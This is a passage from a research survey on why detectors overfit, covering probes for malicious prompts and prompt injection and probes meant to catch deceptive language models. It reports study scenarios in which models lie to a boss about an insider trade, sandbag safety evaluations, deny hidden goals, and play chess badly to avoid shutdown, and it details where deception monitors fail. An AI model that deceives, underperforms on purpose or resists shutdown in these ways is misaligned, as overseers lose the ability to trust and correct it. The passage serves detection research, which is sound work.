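| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. One Llama probe wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing. The probe had been using AdvBench's phrasing as a shortcut.

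A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most pairs of collections, so testing a probe on held-out prompts from the same sources could not show whether it had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

With only two collections, any difference between them predicts the label. Training on many datasets should make such shortcuts less reliable, and Fomin's results suggest that it helps. His Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench after training on all the other datasets, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

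### Leaving out one source at a time

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For testing, he merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains the classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Nearly every test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that also supplied many of the training prompts.

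Leave-one-source-out testing divides the prompts by dataset instead:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Score the probe on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each of the 17 datasets has been the unseen one.
5. Report a score for each dataset, and calculate one AUC from all the predictions together.

For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of malicious–benign pairs that the probes ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four language models that Fomin compared, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B.

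The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On the jayavibhav dataset, a Llama probe was 94.5% accurate when its training data included other prompts from that dataset, and 69.1% accurate when it didn't. On SafeGuard, the accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, but the samples are too large for chance to explain the 25-point gap on jayavibhav.

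Results for one language model did not predict results for another, either. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the injections and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin flagged prompts with a probability above 0.5, but the best threshold for an unseen dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The combined AUC can have the same problem, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes. However, AUC within individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so on some of them no threshold would have separated malicious prompts from benign ones well.

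Reuse of test cases can explain little of the gap. Fomin compared only a few settings, and for three of the models he chose the layer that did best on unseen datasets, which would make the gap look smaller. About a tenth of the prompts, all benign, are exact copies of prompts in other datasets, so some "unseen" prompts were in the training data. This flaw would also make the gap look smaller.

The gap is therefore mostly distribution shift. Changes over time are unlikely to be the main cause, because the test holds out both old and new datasets. The more likely cause is that each dataset is narrow, as with the hospital collections.

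### Can a classifier name the source?

Fomin suspected that datasets containing only malicious or only benign examples made cross-validation too easy. His benchmark includes 10,000 emails from Enron, all benign. A probe that recognises their layout can label every one correctly without learning anything about threats.

Suppose a classifier can identify only which dataset a prompt came from, and scores each prompt by the share of that dataset that is malicious. Given the datasets' sizes and malicious shares, it would be right on 90% of prompts in cross-validation and have an AUC of about 0.97. On an unseen dataset, it would have no basis for its scores. The real probe's AUC of 0.996 is higher, so it had learned something besides the source, but a classifier could get most of that score without knowing anything about attacks.

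Researchers can check whether datasets are this recognisable by training a classifier to name the source of each example. Torralba and Efros introduced the test for photographs in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Their classifier picked the correct dataset out of 12 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, according to *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition* (2022). Modern networks do much better. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), even a linear classifier using the features of an already trained network reached 78% on more recent photo collections. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that researchers now use the test on many kinds of data, including brain scans and text.

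Fomin's classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. It used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For Llama, the list had 131,072 features, of which about 47 were active at a time. A classifier that used the original activations instead was 89.1% accurate.

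This result shows that information about the source is easy to find in the activations, but not that a probe for malicious prompts relies on it. Office emails and attempts to extract a password would differ even in a perfectly designed benchmark.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for such reliance, Fomin measured how stable each feature's weight was. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

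r<sub>j</sub> = the lowest value of w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. The weight stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when most datasets are left out one at a time, but falls to 0.3 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on that dataset.

Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) fell below this cutoff for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

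An unstable feature isn't necessarily a shortcut. Six of Llama's 14 unstable features depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. Mosscap contains nearly all the extraction attempts in the benchmark, so even a feature that correctly recognised such attempts would lose weight if Mosscap were missing.

When Fomin removed all 14 unstable features, the average AUC on unseen mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried enough of the same information to make up for the loss. He therefore doesn't claim that the unstable features cause the gap. The result doesn't rule out other shortcuts, though, because a probe could still identify a dataset from many weak signals spread over thousands of features.

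### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies:

- training the classifier against a second network that tried to name the dataset,
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset,
- giving prompts from smaller datasets more weight, in two versions,
- balancing the kinds of attack,
- balancing malicious and benign prompts, and
- setting the unstable features to zero in the Gemma probe.

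Their effects on overall performance on unseen datasets ranged from a 1.75-point loss to a 0.7-point gain, so none came close to closing the gap.

Removing the directions that identified the dataset caused the largest loss. Accuracy fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, though it rose by 21 points on one dataset of injected emails. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so information about the source seems to overlap with information about the threat. This overlap is hard to avoid when a benchmark has only one dataset for a particular kind of attack.

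The mixed datasets are also evidence against the simplest explanation, that a probe only identifies which dataset a prompt comes from. Half of the prompts in jayavibhav are malicious, so knowing that a prompt comes from that dataset hardly helps to label it. Yet the gap in accuracy averaged 12.5 points on five mixed datasets. A probe could still learn how the malicious and benign prompts within one dataset differ in style, but that requires more than identifying the source.

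Part of the gap may also come from kinds of attack missing from the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The probe caught about 71% of such requests when Fomin left out one of these datasets at a time, and 45% when he left out both. Leaving out a dataset can therefore remove useful information about a threat as well as a shortcut.

The follow-up study by David and Fomin modestly improved detection by adding a short instruction after the user's message that told the language model to classify the input. They trained and read the probe at the end of that instruction. On unseen datasets, average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but by only 0.6 for Qwen, which already did well. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", while just telling Llama to read carefully did not help.

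The meaningful labels had an advantage when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, they raised Llama's average recall from 31% to 51%, whereas "A" and "B" lowered it. David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the original gap, and they advise against tailoring the instruction to one benchmark because the benefit did not extend to other kinds of prompt in a preliminary test.

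### Ready-made detectors on unfamiliar prompts

Detectors that anyone can download have the same weakness. The company deepset published a small set of prompts and a classifier trained on it. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested this classifier on the set's test portion, where it caught 59 of the 60 injections and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts. On Akhi's own prompts, it caught every attack but flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts.

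In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme contrast for a detector made by Protect AI. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts that the researchers considered new to it. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

However, the second test also involved a different task. Its prompts came from *JailbreakBench* (2024), which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Protect AI's prompt-injection detector does not detect jailbreaks, according to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. Fomin likewise found that it caught none of the plain harmful requests in his benchmark but all of the extraction attempts. The F1 of zero on the second test also depends on the threshold, since flagging all 200 prompts would have given 0.667. The AUC of 0.600 was poor but slightly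 better than chance.

GuardNet, a detector that combines three small neural networks, scored an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 prompts but only 0.71 on the 200. The 0.92 is probably inflated, because Neves and colleagues scored eight versions on the same 50 prompts and reported each version's F1 at the threshold that worked best on those prompts. For the final version, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92.

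Measured by AUC, however, the changes also helped on new prompts. The final version led an earlier one by 1.5 points on the 50 reused prompts (0.947 against 0.932) and by almost ten points on the 200 new ones (0.747 against 0.650). If the changes had only fitted the 50 reused prompts, the lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Both tests are small, but they suggest that most of the overall drop came from the different kind of prompt.

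*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reported that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones, so overfitting may account for only part of the fall.

### Adding the missing attacks

When a classifier fails on a new kind of attack, the obvious fix is to add examples of that attack to the training data. Akhi tested this with a classifier trained on artificial prompts. It was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the training pool, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On a test with new wording and three types of attack absent from training, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for flagging every prompt.

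Akhi then added 24 examples of two of the missing attack types. Accuracy on a test of those two types and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding up to 120 examples brought no further gain. The improvement also seemed to extend to new templates, because the classifier caught every attack built from templates that did not appear among the 24 examples.

Another test used harmless prompts in the same unusual formats as the added attacks. For one of the two types, the repair raised the share of attacks caught from 23% to 96% but lowered the share of harmless prompts classified correctly from 92% to 9%. The classifier had learned to flag the format whatever the prompt asked for. BERT had learned the same kind of shortcut from HateCheck's altered spellings.

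None of the 418 harmless prompts in the test that produced the 96.5% score had either format, so the score did not reflect the damage. Protect AI's detector was the most accurate classifier on Akhi's main test, at 93.6%, but it correctly classified only 12% of the harmless prompts in this format.

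## Deception detectors for language models: when fresh cases are hard to obtain

Akhi could repair a prompt classifier by writing 24 new attacks, because anyone who reads a malicious prompt can see what the attacker is asking for. Deception is harder to recognise. A deception detector judges from a language model's text or activations whether the model is deceiving someone. The text alone may not be enough to tell, because when two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, only one of them may be lying.

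Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Many researchers instead study lying, which they define as stating something the model believes to be false. For both, the cases that matter most would come from capable future systems that hide their aims, and nobody has a collection of such cases.

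Today's models rarely deceive anyone unprompted, so researchers create nearly all their cases. The simplest way is to instruct a model to lie, and another is to give it a motive. In one scenario from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a model learns that its operators will shut it down if its chess rating passes 1,200, and it then chooses a bad move and defends it.

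Researchers can also train a secret into a model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model translated "I went" into French using the feminine form, "je suis allée", but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

### A probe trained on two instructions

Many later studies compare their detectors with one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression worked best.

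*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Apollo team made the training data. The team told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplied the same simple statement as the model's reply in both cases. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe saw "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the sentence true or false. The probe could therefore learn only how the two instructions changed the activations.

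The test scenarios were much richer. In one, a model acting as a trading bot makes a forbidden trade on an insider tip and then must answer its boss's questions about it. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. AUC exceeded 0.96 on such tests, and the team reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The method called for one average score per reply and a threshold that 1% of harmless replies would exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the replies and set the threshold on those. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a set of role-play cases from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. This calibration error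 is unrelated to overfitting.

The probe also flagged honest replies as deceptive. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they respond to the difference between recalling facts and making things up. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with the Apollo instructions flagged the answer as deceptive.

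On a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, this kind of probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten collections of deceptive and honest replies, with a range of 0.374 to 0.984. But when a new probe was trained on 80% of a collection and tested on the rest, its AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. Someone who had only one of those nine collections would have concluded from the held-out cases that the problem was nearly solved.

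Natarajan and colleagues also wrote 16 pairs of instructions for particular types of deception, such as white lies and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each collection raised the average AUC to 0.797. Some of that gain could have been luck, because they chose each probe by its score on the same collection. To check, they split each collection randomly in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Luck therefore explains only part of the choice, but because both halves come from the same collection, this test can't show which probe would work best on a new one.

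### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover more kinds of lie, which they sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie was about. Cooney and colleagues report that two families of detector performed close to chance on the benchmark in many settings. One is the Apollo type of probe, and the other asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect statement and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

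Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, repeated part of the comparison on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained general probes on separate examples of lies, including 1,000 from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. One general probe read the model's reply. Another read a follow-up, in which they asked whether the reply was deceptive and filled in the answer "No". For comparison, they trained further probes on the follow-ups from half of each setting and tested them on the other half. These are the AUCs at the deeper of the two layers they tried:

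| What the model lies about | General probe on the reply | General probe on the follow-up | Probe trained on half of this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, under instruction (for example, claiming to be human) | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, when the truth could help someone do harm | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
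| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last two columns use the same kind of activations, so the difference between them comes from the training cases. The general probes did worst on lies about dangerous knowledge, where an AUC of 0.13 means the honest answer got the higher deception score in 87% of pairs. The original benchmark includes a similar result, an AUC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes evidently found a real signal, but it was reversed in this setting. One possible reason is that a model's false denial of dangerous knowledge looks much like an ordinary refusal, while in the honest answer the model admits to something that safety training discourages.

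### Lies that researchers train into a model

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told under instruction with lies from 13 models they had trained to hide something. Besides the two older methods, they tested a new probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that pass, for which chance is 0.5. The table gives medians:

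| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUC fell less than balanced accuracy, so some of the loss comes from thresholds that did not suit the new cases.

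The researchers also tested a model that was instructed, rather than trained, to keep the secret about the user's gender. The Apollo probe was no better than chance at its threshold, so it failed on this kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that its weaker result on the trained models came from the training.

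These losses are due to distribution shift. The cause seems to be that the detectors were built from narrow collections of cases, and there's little sign that deception is harder to detect in newer models. Across 31 open models, detectors of instructed lies tended to do better on more capable models.

A detector's score on models with implanted behaviours depends partly on how the models were trained, even when the behaviour is the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models that don't disclose them when asked. They had an AI agent investigate each model with various auditing tools. The agent found a behaviour more easily when the researchers had implanted it by training on artificial documents rather than on demonstrations of the behaviour.

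### What a label of deception requires

All these scores assume that the labels are right. To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the model believed and whether it gave that reply to affect someone else's beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet establish this reliably enough to evaluate a detector.

The study of animals offers a distinction between misleading others and acting in order to change what they believe. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog. Researchers can test this by changing what the other party seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour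 changes too, but few collections of deception examples include such tests.

Role-play causes a second difficulty. In MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a vault is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and adrenaline, as if it were writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor saying false lines on stage, rather than trying to fool anyone.

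A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, but a researcher who had asked about its identity before giving the prompt would label the claim a lie.

Researchers have found label errors in deception datasets. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the multiple-choice questions that Liars' Bench uses for lies under pressure. The checking model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If a question has two defensible answers, a model can switch between them without lying. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed them. In many of these cases, a model had seemed to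 give in to a user's opinion but may only have varied its answer at random.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of intent.** These are easier to produce, but a researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- **Use the model's written reasoning.** This works when a model writes that it intends to deceive. But every labelled case then contains such a statement, so a detector may learn to recognise the statement and miss deception without one.
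- **Train a known belief into the model.** Someone then has to check that the belief took hold, which is as hard as checking any other belief.
- **Study deception that arises in ordinary use.** Actions reveal more than words, but there are also more innocent explanations to rule out.
- **Hope that detectors built on simple cases will transfer.** They may, but nobody can test this without examples of the serious kind.

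Cooney and colleagues tried the second and third together. They trained models to reason openly about their secrets, kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief, and tested some of the models in new situations. The better model with a secret about gender acted on it in 78% of the new cases. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to treat the user as a woman, had assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases. But selecting replies by their reasoning makes the evaluation circular. Researchers must catch a lie to prove it, so their collections leave out lies that no method can catch. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these cases, partly because the researchers had used the reasoning to select them.

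### Transfer across unlike cases

Supporters of deception detectors can reply that a detector doesn't need perfect labels to be useful. If it works on many manufactured cases that have little in common, it has probably learned something those cases share with real deception. Cooney and colleagues agree that a detector that responds only to something correlated with lying could still help an auditor who has other evidence, but they don't think current detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes.

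Researchers disagree about whether varied cases produce that kind of transfer. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 replies in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. On the types of lie in the training data, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what they got by simply asking the model, and combining more types didn't help. Training on false denials of the ability to draw with text characters did help with another kind of feigned inability, playing chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors seemed to have learned surface features of each setting.

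Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether the model's last statement is false. For example, the model may give a wrong answer and then claim to have answered accurately. This avoids most of the labelling problem, since nobody has to discover a hidden belief.

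They then tested probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven models from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a goal the model had from true denials of goals it lacked. The AUC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, and was 0.81 and 0.83 for two others and 0.63 for the last. The probes also detected false statements by Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This result is especially valuable because the researchers hadn't trained those models to lie.

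These tests were easier than they may look because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only political answers that a judge model rated as clearly true or clearly deceptive, and only lies about hidden goals that showed in the model's reasoning. In most of the 28 sources, someone also asks the model whether its answer was accurate, and the researchers added a similar question to the denials in the test. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to that question worked as well as the best probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

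Their experiment also does not show whether the variety of sources caused the transfer. Larger training sets gave better results on a separate test with AI agents, but every set drew on all 28 sources, so only the number of transcripts varied.

A detector with a high AUC can still be of little use when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 19% at 1%.

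### Repeated fixing with a few recipes

Suppose a detector misses lies in the insider-trading scenario. Its builders can generate 1,000 variants with other companies and bosses, retrain the detector on 900 of them and test it on the remaining 100. A high score would show that the retrained detector works in this scenario. It would be little evidence that the detector catches other kinds of lies, because the test cases share their motive, format and labeling method with the training cases. However many variants they generate, the builders still can't test the detector on types of failure they don't know how to produce.

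The number of recipes therefore limits what a test can show. Suppose a detector's true AUC varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is close to the spread that Natarajan and colleagues found, and that sampling noise adds a typical error of 0.03 to each measured AUC. With ten recipes, the standard error of the average is

√((0.16² + 0.03²) / 10) ≈ 0.051.

Ten times as many cases from the same recipes would reduce this only to about 0.0507, whereas doubling the number of recipes would reduce it to 0.036. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the recipes as a random sample of all deception, and five of the ten collections in that study came from a single benchmark, MASK.

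In Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held in July 2026, teams built lie detectors for models that the organisers had induced to lie in different ways. Teams could submit a new version every half hour, which allowed repeated tuning. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes how two researchers, whose team led for most of the month, produced about 290 detector modules with the help of coding agents. Their probes often did well on the development data but fell towards chance, or below it, on the leaderboard's data. When the team later ran five of its probes on a wider range of cases, every one ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one collection.

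The leaderboard also became less useful near the top, where two submissions could differ by only a few thousandths in AUC but behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of lie. The team finished with an AUC of 0.945, but the organisers had not yet released the results on the hidden test data when the team wrote its account, so the score doesn't show how much the team had gained by tuning to the leaderboard.

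A recipe can also contain a shortcut that its own held-out cases share. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which a model was asked a trivia question and gave exactly the same reply, that it did not know the answer. Earlier tests had shown that it knew half of the answers, so half of the replies counted as lies. Other language models, acting as judges, still distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have judged how likely any model was to know the answer, because a judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label with an AUC of about 0.82. That method would fail on a lie about something only the suspect model knows, such as its own goal.

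When labels are uncertain, builders can also raise a detector's score by concluding that the model wasn't really lying in the cases the detector missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the model on which AUC was 0.63, whose makers had trained it to do badly at mathematics. They supported it with a second method of reading the model's activations, and AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They may well be right, but if builders re-examine only the cases their detector gets wrong and drop the doubtful ones, the score will rise even though the detector hasn't changed.

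## Tests that reveal the problem, and ways to limit it

When a detector does worse on new cases, the remedy depends on the cause. If the builders reused their test cases too often, they need a better-guarded test set. If the cases were too narrow, they need more varied ones, and if the world has changed, they need recent ones. Testing on different kinds of new cases can help separate these causes. In every test, builders should score the original and repaired detectors on the same new cases, so that they don't mistake a harder batch for a failed repair.

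### New cases for each cause

Testing on a new sample from the same source and period measures the effect of reusing the development cases. The easiest way to get such a sample is to set cases aside at random before the first fix, though this leaves the builders fewer labelled cases to learn from. A team that did not do this has to repeat the original collection and labelling, which is hard to do exactly. Even a careful attempt to rebuild the ImageNet test set produced harder images than intended. If the repaired detector's lead over the original is clearly smaller on the new sample than on the development cases, that is a sign of overfitting. A good result does not rule out that the development cases were too narrow, because the new sample has the same gaps.

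Testing a detector on cases from an unseen source or failure type can reveal that it is overfitted to the cases used to build it. Leave-one-source-out testing did this for malicious prompts, and holding out failure classes did it for HateCheck. The detector must be retrained for each held-out source, which takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a large model. People can't forget messages they have read, so a team using hand-written rules needs to test them on a source that none of the rule writers has seen.

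A low score on an unseen source may come from harder text or different labels rather than from development cases that were too narrow. Narrow cases become a more likely explanation if a detector trained on that source does well there. Even if a detector does well on every source the team holds out, the team can't tell how it would do on a source that nobody has collected.

To look for changes over time, the builders freeze the detector and its threshold, then score it on batches of later cases. Each batch should be a random sample from the same source, labelled under the same instructions, and should include innocent cases. A steady decline in the score suggests the world is changing, but the later batches could also be harder. A second detector trained on recent cases helps separate these explanations. If it does well on the later batches while the frozen detector declines, difficulty alone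 can't explain the decline.

This test takes time and requires continual labelling. A quicker version is to train a detector only on cases from before a past date and test it on later cases, but the builders may already know what changed after that date. Miyachi and Uys tested a frozen deepfake detector on public batches with weekly dates, so outsiders can check that none of the fakes existed when BitMind froze the detector. But the first batch came more than two months after the freeze, so the test could not detect an earlier drop in performance.

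Tests on later data cannot reveal a fault until the change that triggers it has happened, so they would have missed the flaw in SpamAssassin's date rule until 2010.

### Plotting the score against the number of fixes

The test most specific to repeated fixing uses the detector's whole history:

1. Before the first fix, divide a random sample of cases into a development set and a sealed set.
2. Number the fixes and save each version of the detector.
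3. Make every change without looking at the sealed cases or any score on them.
4. At the end, score all the saved versions on both sets.
5. Plot both scores against the number of fixes.

Suppose a team draws 1,500 spam messages at random, uses 500 for development and seals the other 1,000. Its filter catches 400 of the 500. The team reads the misses, writes fixes and saves a version after every five. These are invented results for ten versions:

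| Version | Fixes | Recall, development set | Recall, sealed set | 95% interval, sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 79.8% | 77.2–82.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 85.0% | 82.3% | 79.8–84.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 87.6% | 84.1% | 81.7–86.2% |
| 4 | 15 | 89.4% | 85.2% | 82.9–87.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 91.0% | 85.8% | 83.5–87.8% |
| 6 | 25 | 92.4% | 85.7% | 83.4–87.7% |
| 7 | 30 | 93.8% | 86.0% | 83.7–88.0% |
| 8 | 35 | 95.0% | 85.9% | 83.6–87.9% |
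| 9 | 40 | 96.4% | 85.6% | 83.3–87.6% |
| 10 | 45 | 97.6% | 85.8% | 83.5–87.8% |

The development scores have no confidence intervals because the usual formula is valid only if nobody used the cases to change the detector. The first 20 fixes improved the detector, raising recall by 11 points on the development set and by 6 on the sealed set. The next 25 raised recall by another 6.6 points on the development set but did not raise it on the sealed set.

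The intervals for versions 5 and 10 are each more than four points wide, which may look too wide to show that progress stopped. But both versions ran on the same messages, so only the messages on which they differ matter. Suppose each version catches 20 sealed messages that the other misses. The 95% interval for the difference in recall is then

0 ± 1.96 × √40 / 1,000, or about ±1.2 percentage points.

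The last 25 fixes therefore probably added no more than 1.2 points.

The fixes may still have been good. The reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate suggests that completely repairing 25 rare failure types would add about one point here, which is within the interval. The team can find out whether the fixes were narrow or the failure types were rare by testing the filter on new examples of those types.

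Version 7 has the highest sealed score, but it leads version 10 by only two messages. If the team ships version 7 because of its score, it has used the sealed set to choose a version and needs another set for an unbiased score. The team should also plot the false positive rate on sealed legitimate mail, since recall doesn't count legitimate messages that the fixes caused the detector to flag.

Bertran and colleagues saw curves of this shape for the AI agents that could read the validation cases. Validation and held-out results usually moved together early in a run. Later, the validation score kept improving while the held-out score stalled or fell.

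The researchers also found that short summaries of the agents' strategies can reveal overfitting without held-out cases. They suspected overfitting if a fresh agent working from a summary of at most 128 tokens scored more than 5% worse, in relative terms, on validation. This rule flagged all 38 checkpoints where they had found overfitting, and six of the other 64. Builders of a rule-based detector could try something similar by describing a fix in one sentence and asking a colleague who has not seen the failure to implement it. This extension is untested, and the overfitting in the experiment was unusually severe.

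Testing each accepted change separately on held-out cases shows which changes brought no real improvement. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. The simplest method kept the best proposal whenever it raised the score on a reused set of 2,000 cases. When the researchers later checked every accepted change on 50,000 held-out cases, they found that 75 of about 390 changes over 30 runs, or 19%, had brought no improvement.

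Even so, accuracy on the held-out cases rose by an average of 7.0 points per run, and the reused set overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. Many of the useless changes must have done little harm. A few may have been tiny real improvements that looked like losses by chance in the final check.

### How many sealed cases are enough

The number of cases needed to tell a real gain from noise depends on how often the two versions differ. Let g be the true gain and d the share of cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For a test with a 5% risk of mistaking noise for a change and an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size g, the team needs about

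n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² = 7.84 × d / g².

Suppose a repaired spam filter catches 7% of spam messages that the old one missed and misses 2% that the old one caught. The filters disagree on 9% of spam, so d is 0.09, and the repaired filter catches 5 percentage points more, so g is 0.05. The number of spam messages needed, n, is then 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 280. If a tenth of the mail is spam, the team has to label about 2,800 messages to find them.

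| Share of cases on which the versions differ | Cases needed for a 5-point gain | Cases needed for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 980 |
| 9% | 280 | 1,760 |
| 15% | 470 | 2,940 |

Testing the old and new filters on the same cases takes much less labelling. With a separate sample for each filter, the team would need about 900 spam messages in each sample to detect a rise from 80% to 85%.

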